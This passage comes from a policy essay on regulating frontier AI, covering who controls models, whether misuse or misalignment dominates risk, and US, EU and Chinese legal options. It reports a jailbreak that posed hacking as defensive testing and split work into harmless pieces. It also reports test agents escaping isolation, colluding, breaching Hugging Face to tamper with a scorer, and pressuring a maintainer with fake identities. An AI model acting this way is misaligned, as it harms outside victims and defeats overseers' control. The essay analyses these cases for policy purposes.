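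The number of suppliers also affects what a government can do. Hegseth could do without Anthropic because he had other companies to choose from. If Anthropic had been the only licensed developer, its refusal would have mattered more, but the government would also have had only one company to pressure. Licensing would make that pressure easier to apply, because officials who can withdraw a licence can also ask for favours. The power to approve releases creates the same temptation. According to another Mondaq article, in 2026 the US government sought unrestricted use of AI for itself while limiting foreigners' access to the most advanced models. Together, these policies may reduce theft, but they also concentrate control.

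Davidson and colleagues' proposal to share access eases the tension somewhat. If several independent parties can use a model through an interface, the weights can stay in a few well-guarded places without giving a small group exclusive use of the model's abilities. But whoever hosts the model can cut the others off, and a host plotting a coup would do so on the day it began. At least one other party would therefore need a comparable model under its own control, which would add some risk of theft.

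### Rules that bear on this risk

| Rule | What it requires | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Shared approval | Several people must agree before anyone opens the weights, removes safeguards or retrains the model | The leader may choose the approvers |
| Logs | A record of what insiders and officials ask the model to do, which they cannot alter | Logs are useless if only the leader's subordinates read them |
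| Disclosure | The developer tells outsiders how capable its internal models are, which rules they follow and who uses them | The developer may leave things out |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Outsiders examine the training data and the model itself | A well-hidden loyalty may escape them |
| Checks on state use | The legislature sets limits, inspectors enforce them, and the army buys from several suppliers | A leader who controls the legislature can repeal the limits |

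Requiring several people to approve an action is a strong safeguard if they decide independently. If each of three approvers has a 5% chance of agreeing to something wrongful, the chance that all three agree is one in 8,000. If all three owe their jobs to the person making the request, that chance could be close to the 5% for a single approver. A company could give one of the approvals to someone the chief executive can't dismiss.

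Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but this log doesn't provide outside oversight because Anthropic can't see the scores. The system also has no way to block a request. The department has good reasons to keep military secrets from a supplier, but an inspector with a security clearance who reports to the legislature could read such records without giving the company any say over operations.

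A licence to train would affect wrongful control mainly through the conditions attached to it, because a leader can misuse a finished model without training anything, and planting a hidden loyalty would probably take only a little fine-tuning. A licensing authority could require shared approval, logs and outside audits for as long as the developer keeps the model. The authority would have much less power over a head of government, particularly one who appoints its director. Limits on the state's use therefore need a separate law and an enforcer whom the head of government cannot dismiss.

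## Is human misuse the main risk?

A thief with a copy of the weights, an intruder with someone else's login and a general planning a coup are all people, and the law has long experience with people. Some supporters of strict access rules go a step further and claim that people like these account for most of the danger from advanced AI. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Models do serious harm mainly when a person directs them to.
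2. Models become dangerous in human hands before they become dangerous on their own.
3. Law can act only on people.
4. So restricting who has access to advanced models removes most of the risk.

"Most of the risk" could mean the most frequent harm or the harm with the highest expected cost, including rare disasters. A thousand frauds that cost $1 million each add up to $1 billion, but a single disaster with a 1% chance of costing $1 trillion has an expected cost of $10 billion. Past incidents are good evidence about the frauds but poor evidence about the disaster, whether a person or a model would cause it.

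At least two other kinds of risk could also be the main one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes malicious use from malfunctions and systemic risks. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, loss of control over a model counts as a malfunction, and the systemic risks include harm to the labour market and to human autonomy. Systemic risks arise from huge numbers of people using AI for ordinary, lawful purposes, so an access rule would reduce them only if it stopped much of that use.

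### What people have done with models

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its tool for programmers. It attributed the activity to a group that it believes, with high confidence, is sponsored by the Chinese state (*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). The group tried to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 (Paul, Weiss, *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*).

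The human operators chose the targets and built a system that set Claude to work on each one. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so the operators told it that it was doing defensive tests for a security firm, and they split the job into small pieces that looked harmless. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. If those percentages measure labour, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations as without AI. The real gain was probably smaller, because Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret.

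Other attackers soon worked the same way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the hacking cases, AI agents carried out or coordinated the attack, while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. One suspected affiliate of the criminal group ShinyHunters copied login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic also found a hacktivist with stolen access keys running a campaign against several victims, which would have required many skilled people a year earlier.

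Anthropic (2026) studied 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About 560 of them (67.3%) had used AI for attack tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The most dangerous users differed from the rest in how well they coordinated AI systems to do the work, and no longer in technical skill.

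These reports support premise 1, since a person chose the victims in each case. But they all come from one company, Anthropic, which decides what to publish and says that the cases in its September report are not typical. Anthropic can't see what people do with open-weight models on their own machines, so it may well underestimate misuse. It also finds mostly misuse because that is what its team looks for, so its reports are a poor guide to how often models cause harm that nobody asked for.

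Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and notes that their safeguards greatly reduce their ability to do harmful hacking tasks. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to restrict access, but it may also mean that attackers were content with weaker models, or that Anthropic missed something. Meanwhile, the models keep improving. ITPro's *An 'unprecedented cyber incident'* links to a report in which OpenAI says that its newer model Astra can "develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels", which are working attacks on flaws the software's makers don't know about.

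### A biology trial with novices

A hacker needs little more than a computer, but someone who wants to make a biological weapon also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners with the practical part. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them five tasks that together resemble the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. (The virus in the trial is a common laboratory tool that isn't known to cause disease.)

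The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Everyone worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025, without protocols or a teacher.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. The group with AI did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. That group also got further through most procedures. In an analysis they added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as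 their most helpful resource.

This is good news about amateurs using the chatbots of mid-2025, but the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of people to finish without AI and 40.4% with it. So few finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the share who finished from 6.6% without AI to about 12% with it.

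The study's other limits could have skewed its results in either direction. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so a real project would be harder. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded an image for analysis, so more practised users might have done better. Trained biologists, who can tell when a model is wrong, did not take part. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, and both general and specialised models have improved since.

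WDBO carried an Associated Press report in September 2026 that Anthropic had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons. This shows that some people attempt such research, but not that they would have succeeded in making a weapon. For now, there is much stronger evidence of serious misuse in hacking than in biology, although a biological attack could kill far more people.

### When nobody ordered the attack

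In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. ITPro reports that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both made less likely to refuse hacking tasks. They were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a model-sharing site that no one at OpenAI had told them to attack. The breach exposed internal datasets and user credentials.

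OpenAI let three outsiders investigate the agents' behaviour. Two worked for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, and the third worked for Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports their findings from a total of six days at the company. Greenblatt's (2026) summary, which has the same title, puts the number of agents at about 1,200. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they traded information on a message board that OpenAI had not approved, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

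OpenAI first said the models were trying to get solutions to the test. But investigators read the agents' written reasoning and found that agents most often joined the attack to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Others did look for solutions to particular tasks, or for credentials and computing resources that the agents could share. The agents were trying to pass the test and saw Hugging Face as useful for that, and they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

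The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but they relied on it for about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from July 7–13. Their agreement with the company excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and the extent of the breach from the investigation. A model's written reasoning may not accurately show what drives its behaviour, so the finding about motive is less certain than the finding that nobody ordered the attack.

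Later that month, something similar happened at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are rough because the runs were not independent. Some agents left behind accounts and instructions that later agents used.

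One agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure a volunteer maintainer into accepting the code, but a human maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, though it acknowledges that several cases came close.

The conditions were unusual. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* explains that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters, so they did not break out of anything. In some runs, a mistake in the task description also led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. But some agents behaved this way even with correct instructions, and AISI can't yet tell how far they understood that the people were real.

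In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) calls such conduct "genie behavior". The name fits because a genie grants the wish in a way the person never wanted.

A defender of premise 1 could reply that people still set the tasks, weakened the safeguards and, at AISI, opened the internet connection. Some of these testers were careless, but that is not misuse, because they had no wish to harm Hugging Face or an open-source volunteer. A better reply is that criminals and spies have probably done much more damage so far. This makes premise 1 plausible as a description of most harm up to 2026, but a model can still attack someone without a malicious person behind it.

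### Which danger comes first

*Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk*, a post on an online forum, defends premise 2 by arguing that AI improves gradually, so systems that can do great damage when asked will exist before any system surpasses people at everything. For example, the image generator DALL-E blocked pornography and pictures of famous people, but users promptly made both when the less restricted Stable Diffusion appeared. Similarly, someone who asks each new model to destroy humanity should succeed before someone who asks for something harmless causes a disaster by accident.

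Several readers disagreed. One pointed out that misuse of a weaker system would prevent the later danger only if the misuse were itself an existential catastrophe, which he thought unlikely. He also thought that a model able to destroy humanity on request would appear only very shortly before one able to do so unprompted, so preventing the first disaster would gain little time for preventing the second.

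The post also puts numbers on the order of events. A philanthropic fund had estimated a 15% chance that humanity would lose control of human-level AI and suffer an existential catastrophe, assuming that someone builds such AI by 2070. The post treats this as the chance given that humanity has already survived misuse:

$$P(\text{loss of control}) = P(\text{survive misuse}) \times P(\text{loss of control} \mid \text{survive misuse})$$

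The post concludes that the overall chance is well below 5%. But adjusting only for the chance of surviving misuse would bring 15% below 5% only if that chance were less than one in three. If misuse had a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, the figure would fall only from 15% to 13.5%. The post reaches its lower figure partly by assuming that work against misuse would also make models safer, or that misuse would lead governments to slow research. Either assumption may be true, but it doesn't follow from misuse coming first.

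In hacking, the order of events has roughly fit premise 2. Anthropic detected GTG-1002 in September 2025, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face about ten months later. That is very little time for a legislature, and a government that spent it writing rules against misuse alone would now need a second set.

### Where misuse and misalignment meet

In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describes a danger that combines misuse and misalignment. He defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could catastrophically harm a large fraction of humans. He argues that the fastest way for one to arise is for somebody to build it on purpose. Once the method is public and the hardware affordable, one or a few people who want to kill everyone could do so. Building the AI would be misuse, but it would then pursue its goal by itself, and the builder might be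 unable to stop it.

Bengio's other routes require no malice. A capable system pursuing any goal may adopt sub-goals that its makers never considered. For example, an army might build an AI to destroy an enemy's computer networks, and the AI might treat people as obstacles. Competition makes this worse, because companies and armies that give their systems more independence may get ahead of those that don't. When Bengio wrote the essay, he thought language models had little or no ability to act on their own. The attack on Hugging Face is a small example of the kind of sub-goal he worried about.

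For Bengio, then, limits on who can build advanced AI are necessary but not sufficient. They could stop someone with genocidal aims from building it, but they would not stop an army, which would presumably have permission to build it.

In his talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, based on research he did at OpenAI, Richard Ngo (2024) would drop the distinction between human misuse and AI pursuing its own goals. He argued that people will increasingly misuse AI by telling an agent to pursue a goal by itself, and that the agent will then behave much as if it had chosen the goal. Many of the defences are also the same. Developers have to monitor both what users ask for and what agents do, and they need similar tools for each. Detecting a model that secretly pursues its own aims is technically similar to detecting one in which somebody has hidden a backdoor.

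Ngo proposes that governments and researchers should instead worry about "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AIs that try to grab power illegitimately. He says the size of the group matters, but it usually doesn't matter whether the humans or the AIs are in charge. For example, keeping capable models out of public hands makes sense if the worst biological weapons come from small groups such as terrorists. But wider access might help the defenders if the weapons come from states, which will have the models anyway.

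The incidents support him on the technical side. GTG-1002's agents and OpenAI's agents both broke into other organisations' systems, and close monitoring would have helped against both. But the Hugging Face agents don't fit his definition very well, since they were after a good score, not power. How an attack begins also matters a great deal to a legislator, because a ban on dangerous users can deter a spy or cut off his access but does nothing about an agent whose user is a well-meaning tester.

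Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, keep the distinction between the two dangers and argue that reducing one can increase the other. They discuss AGI, which they define as a future AI that surpasses humans at virtually every intellectual task. If its goals differ from ours, it may seize power, because power is useful for almost any goal. If it is aligned, meaning it tries to do what its designers or users want, then whoever controls it can use it to dominate everyone else, which they couldn't do with an AI that won't follow instructions.

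They argue that this matters beyond definitions, because common alignment methods make models more helpful and easier to steer. The methods that teach a model to refuse harmful requests can also remove those refusals. People with more access to a model generally have more ways to remove them. Anyone can try to trick a hosted model with prompts, but changing its internal workings directly requires the weights.

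The two philosophers do not think the trade-off is unavoidable. An AI could in principle be aligned with everyone's interests instead of a small group's, or have goals with built-in limits that would make extreme power of little use to it. Making models harder to manipulate may also reduce misuse without making misalignment worse. They admit much of this is speculative, and their survey covers only some alignment methods.

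If they are right, success in alignment research would make misuse a larger share of the remaining risk and possibly increase the risk of misuse itself. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* describes what could go wrong even if models do as they are told, including wars that AI makes more likely and more destructive, lasting totalitarian rule, and societies that can no longer protect themselves against cheap weapons or failures of automated systems. The center is most worried about war. Governments usually direct the use of AI in war, and an access rule would probably exempt them.

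### What access rules can prevent

Premise 3 is true in the sense that nobody can fine or imprison a model. But a law can regulate how a model's holders build, test and supervise it, much as governments make planes safer by regulating manufacturers and airlines. So premise 3 is no reason to regulate only *who* has a model.

Nobody has the figures needed to calculate how much of the total risk an access rule would remove. Suppose that misuse by outsiders makes up 60% of the total risk, and that the rule removes 80% of that misuse risk. The rule would remove 48% of the total, even though misuse was the main danger. It would remove less if some outsiders switched to open-weight models, and more if it also kept careless developers from building dangerous systems.

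The recent cases also show how much depends on the kind of access that a rule restricts.

| Case | Who chose the target | How the model came into use | Effect of a rule on who may train | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Human operators | Accounts with Anthropic | None | Customer checks, monitoring |
| Hacktivist and criminals, 2026 | Human operators | Anthropic's hosted models, in some cases with stolen keys | None | Monitoring, faster cancelling of stolen keys |
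| Hugging Face | The agents | OpenAI's internal test | None, if OpenAI had permission | Better isolation, live monitoring |
| AISI's exercise | The agents | A government test | None | Limits on internet access, live monitoring |
| Bengio's genocidal builder (hypothetical) | The builder | The builder's own training run | Could prevent it | Limits on chips and open weights |

The two human-led cases support restrictions on use, but GTG-1002 gained access even though Anthropic does not sell it in China. Hosting companies would have to check who is behind the accounts, as with distillation.

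Restrictions on use can also hurt the victims of attacks. ITPro reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, the safeguards of hosted models blocked its requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The company instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own servers. If a law had banned such models without giving defenders another way to get help, the investigation would have taken longer. An access rule therefore needs a quick way to approve people responding to an attack.

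If misalignment is the larger danger, the most important rules are those for organisations that already have permission. AISI is applying this lesson to its own tests by adding monitoring that can block an agent during a test and finer controls on internet access. It now wants evaluators to assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions. It also warns that harm can come from agents inside developers and test laboratories, not only from people who misuse public models.

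A government can act before the argument is settled. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung list measures that probably reduce both dangers, such as outside risk assessments before release, clear liability for harm, checks on customers and less racing between developers. They are more doubtful about publishing model weights, which makes misuse easier but also lets independent researchers study safety and keeps power from concentrating in a few hands.

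A rule on who may train could stop an unlicensed group with dangerous plans and exclude developers with poor safety practices. But it would not by itself ensure that a licensed developer's model behaves safely. OpenAI would almost certainly receive a licence under any scheme, and AISI is part of a government. To prevent another incident like the one involving Hugging Face, a regulator would have to impose duties on licence holders, starting with a duty to isolate tests properly.

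METR also wants independent investigations after such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the investigators should find out whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and the developer would have to give the investigators deep access throughout. A law that limits who may handle advanced models would therefore have to allow that access.

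## Legal options, from reporting duties to licences and bans

Suppose an American company plans a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It earns $10 billion a year, has spent $12 billion on AI over the past three years and wants to sell the model in the United States and Europe. In December 2026 the company doesn't need anyone's permission to start. Congress hasn't passed a law that requires it, and neither have the European Union, China, California, New York or Illinois. But some of their laws require the company to tell officials about the run, publish a safety plan or report accidents.

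With 100,000 chips, each as productive as Meta's, the run would take about 87 days, which is shorter than some legal deadlines. It would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP on day 3 and the usual American threshold of 10²⁶ on day 29.

A government has eight main options, which the table lists from the least state power to the most.

| Option | Who decides whether to go ahead | Example | Status in December 2026 |
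|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | The company | EU AI Act | In force |
| Published safety plan | The company | California's SB 53 | In force |
| Incident reports | The company | New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 |
| Outside audit | The company, with an auditor watching | Illinois's SB 315 | Audits from January 2028 |
| Emergency suspension | The company, until an official steps in | Two bills in the US House | Not passed |
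| Approval of each model | The company for training, officials for release | China's rules for generative AI | In force |
| Licence for the developer | Officials, before training starts | Nuclear power plants | No such law for AI training |
| Prohibition | The legislature, for everyone | A proposal by two members of Congress | Not passed |

The order is only rough. A licence that officials grant to everyone who applies gives the state less power than a demanding audit.

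### Notification

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries systemic risk, roughly a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that the model will reach it. The company would know this before the run began, so it could not wait until day 3. It may argue that its model is harmless despite its size, and the Commission decides whether to accept this. Training can continue in the meantime.

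If the company doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can still classify the model. Since August 2, 2026, it can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum is $300 million. The Act generally doesn't apply to a model that never reaches the EU market.

American states are introducing a simpler filing. From January 1, 2027, large developers must have a current disclosure statement on file with Illinois's emergency management agency, according to a summary by the software vendor Carahsoft. New York requires a similar statement.

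The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would extend this to the whole country. A large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid a fee. This is in effect a registration duty, though worded like a licence, because the bill lists no grounds on which officials could refuse a statement. It applies to frontier developers that, over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI.

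The fine for not registering is $10,000 a day, or $870,000 over an 87-day training run. Renting the chips for that run at, say, $2 an hour each would cost about $417 million. The fine alone would therefore hardly deter anyone, although the Attorney General could also ask a court to order compliance. A newcomer would have 90 days to register after first qualifying as a large frontier developer. If it qualified on the day it began its first big run, it could finish training three days before the deadline.

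### Published safety plans

Under California's SB 53, a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It counts as a large one if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the law has required large developers since January 1, 2026 to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to review it at least once a year. They must also publish a report on the abilities, limits and safety tests of each new model before releasing it.

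The company with the 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP run therefore needs a published plan, but it writes the plan itself and no official has to approve it. California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, or 0.01% of the company's annual revenue, if the company breaks its plan, makes false statements or fails to report an incident. Because the company can be penalised for breaking its own plan, it has a reason to promise as little as possible in it.

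California's legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers, before they began training a model, to have a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee later called SB 53 "much narrower" and "very light-touch".

New York and Illinois followed California fairly closely. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, most of Illinois's provisions take effect in January 2027, but those on safety frameworks and audits take effect in January 2028. The plans cover only very large harms. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines catastrophic risk to include a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. Ordinary fraud is far below this level,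 however common it becomes.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, reduce the risks and protect the models against theft, regardless of what the developers commit to in their own plans. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would still write their own plans, but a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for those plans within 180 days of the bill becoming law.

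### Incident reports

On day 60, the company's security staff discover that someone has copied a checkpoint. This is the event officials most need to hear about to prevent misuse, but under California's SB 53 the company might not have to report it. The law counts unauthorised access to the weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury. A thief could keep the copy for months, remove its safeguards and sell it before the company had any duty to tell the state.

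The FRONTIER Act drops that condition. The company would have to report a theft of the weights within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. Even this rule has a gap early in the run, because the bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A checkpoint stolen on day 20 would have taken only about 7 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so it doesn't seem to count. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, developers report serious security breaches, including theft of weights, within five days.

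California gives developers 15 days to report a qualifying incident to its Office of Emergency Services, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) lists Illinois's emergency management agency and Attorney General as the recipients. California and Illinois shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to Carahsoft, a developer that breaks the Illinois law can pay up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

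Large developers in California must also send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Officials can therefore learn about a model that the public has never seen. But the company writes this summary too, and it is the first to judge whether an event is serious enough to report. A regulator without inspectors is unlikely to discover what the company left out.

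### Outside audit

Illinois was the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, requires them to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028 (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026)). The auditor examines compliance, so a company can pass by meeting weak commitments.

The FRONTIER Act would require a similar yearly audit of large developers. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, like the company in the example, would also have to hire an "independent verification organisation" to check whether their plan is adequate. The Commerce Department would license these organisations, but the bill would not require frontier developers themselves to have a licence.

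The verifier would decide whether the safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is hard to judge because nobody has a reliable way to settle disagreements about how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose the model's benefits are worth $50 billion and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The model would pass if the chance of catastrophe were below 5%, so two verifiers who put the chance at 1% and 10% would reach opposite conclusions.

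The developer also chooses and pays the people who judge it. The bill tries to limit this conflict of interest by barring a compliance auditor's fee from depending on the result and requiring a verifier to show that it is independent of the AI industry. The verifier can lose its licence if models it has approved turn out to lack adequate safeguards. At least every six months, it would send its reports to the government and the developer at the same time. An 87-day run could fall entirely between two reports, but the bill also calls for continuous assessment and gives the verifier access, on request, to staff and unredacted records. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce.

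### Emergency suspension

The options described so far leave the decision to train or release a model with the company. A power to suspend lets an official overrule the company. The EU already has this power over models on its market. Two bills would create it in the United States: the FRONTIER Act and the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran.

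| | EU AI Act, Article 93 | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | European Commission | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| When | Where "necessary and appropriate" | On finding an imminent catastrophic risk | After a serious incident |
| What the order can do | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the EU market | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use | Stop a model running, cut off users or shut it down |
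| Time limit | None fixed | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one, renewable | None fixed |
| Highest fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million per day |

Only the FRONTIER Act clearly covers a training run. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains how an order would work. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on preliminary evidence. Unless the danger was too urgent, the Secretary would first have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. A final order would need a written finding. A provisional order and a final order could together halt the company for 135 days, longer than the run itself. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Wilfully disobeying an order would be a crime.

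Under the AI Kill Switch Act, companies would have to maintain the technical means to shut their systems down, and they would have to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Secretary could then order a proportionate response. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration but would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

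The AI Kill Switch Act applies to systems whose computing power costs more than $100 million at American cloud prices. At $2 per chip-hour, the example run costs about four times that. But the bill only covers a system if the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, so a new model would not be covered at first unless officials changed the definitions.

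Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out a more embarrassing gap, which is that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face attack began in such a test, and OpenAI had disclosed it two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill. The exclusion is sensible in purpose because developers need to provoke bad behaviour to study it, but it should end when a model leaves the test environment.

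The bill is also limited in how it deals with stolen models. It lists a model obtaining its own weights without permission as an incident, but not a person stealing them. Even if it listed both, an order could shut down only the copies that the company controls.

Both bills date from July 23, and neither had become law by December 2, 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act is before the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as their caucus chair in November, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends on January 3. The FRONTIER Act is before the Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. The bill had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

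Since then, Trahan has begun to rewrite it. The July version would stop states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk. Her November 19 outline would let stricter state laws survive, but she had not released the full text by November 29 (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)). She may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Any bill that fails to pass by January 3 has to start again in the new Congress. Democrats will control both chambers, but a Republican president who has so far preferred voluntary safeguards can veto what they pass.

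### Approval of each model

Under an approval system, a company may train a model but needs an official decision before releasing it. China comes closest to this among the countries with rules in force. Its interim measures on generative AI, in effect since August 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China. A service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. In practice, regulators test the service and the company waits for them to accept its filing before launching, although the process is formally only registration. If the company breaks the rules, regulators can order corrections and suspend the service.

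The measures exempt research and development that a company doesn't offer to the public in China. So a Chinese developer could also train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP without this approval and use it internally. The review focuses on the content users receive, including politically forbidden, discriminatory or illegal content, so a model could pass and still be very good at breaking into computers.

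In the US Senate, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed a test for more dangerous abilities. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025 would require developers to submit models above 10²⁶ FLOP to the Energy Department for testing before release (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). A developer that released a model without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day. However, the bill doesn't clearly set a pass mark. To turn the test into an approval system, Congress would have to let the department refuse release when a model does badly. The US government also used an export-control directive in 2026 to influence releases without a new statute.

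Approval at release comes too late to prevent theft during training, and it doesn't stop a company's leaders from misusing a model they never release.

### A licence for the developer

A licence can require a developer to get government approval before training a model. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, describes how licensing could work at three stages, using Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as an example. Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train the model there and another before offering it to customers. A government could instead issue a single licence at the start, with conditions that apply for the model's whole life.

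Smith's conditions include secure facilities, protection against insiders, tests during and after training, and monitoring once customers use the model. If the company broke them, the regulator could withdraw the licence, and the company would have to stop. Smith suggests the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or a new agency as the regulator, and warns that it would need its own technical experts and have to work fast.

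American regulators have decades of experience with licences for other dangerous products.

**Aviation.** An aircraft maker can build a prototype without approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but it needs an experimental certificate to fly it. To sell the aircraft, it must show that the design meets safety standards and obtain a type certificate. A production certificate covers the factory's quality system, and each finished plane gets its own airworthiness certificate. A regulator could likewise judge an AI model separately from the company that trains it. Certifying each copy of a model would be pointless because the copies are identical, but certifying each place that stores the weights might be useful.

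The FAA's practice of letting manufacturers' employees do much of the checking is also a warning for AI regulation. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, congressional investigators found that Boeing had withheld from the FAA important information about the plane's flight-control software. An AI regulator would be tempted to delegate in the same way, because most of the experts work for the developers.

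**Medicine.** A drug company can make a new compound and test it on animals before it has permission for human trials. To begin those trials, it files its plans and safety data with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and it can start if the FDA doesn't object within 30 days. The company tests the drug on a few people before it tests many, and needs a separate approval to sell it.

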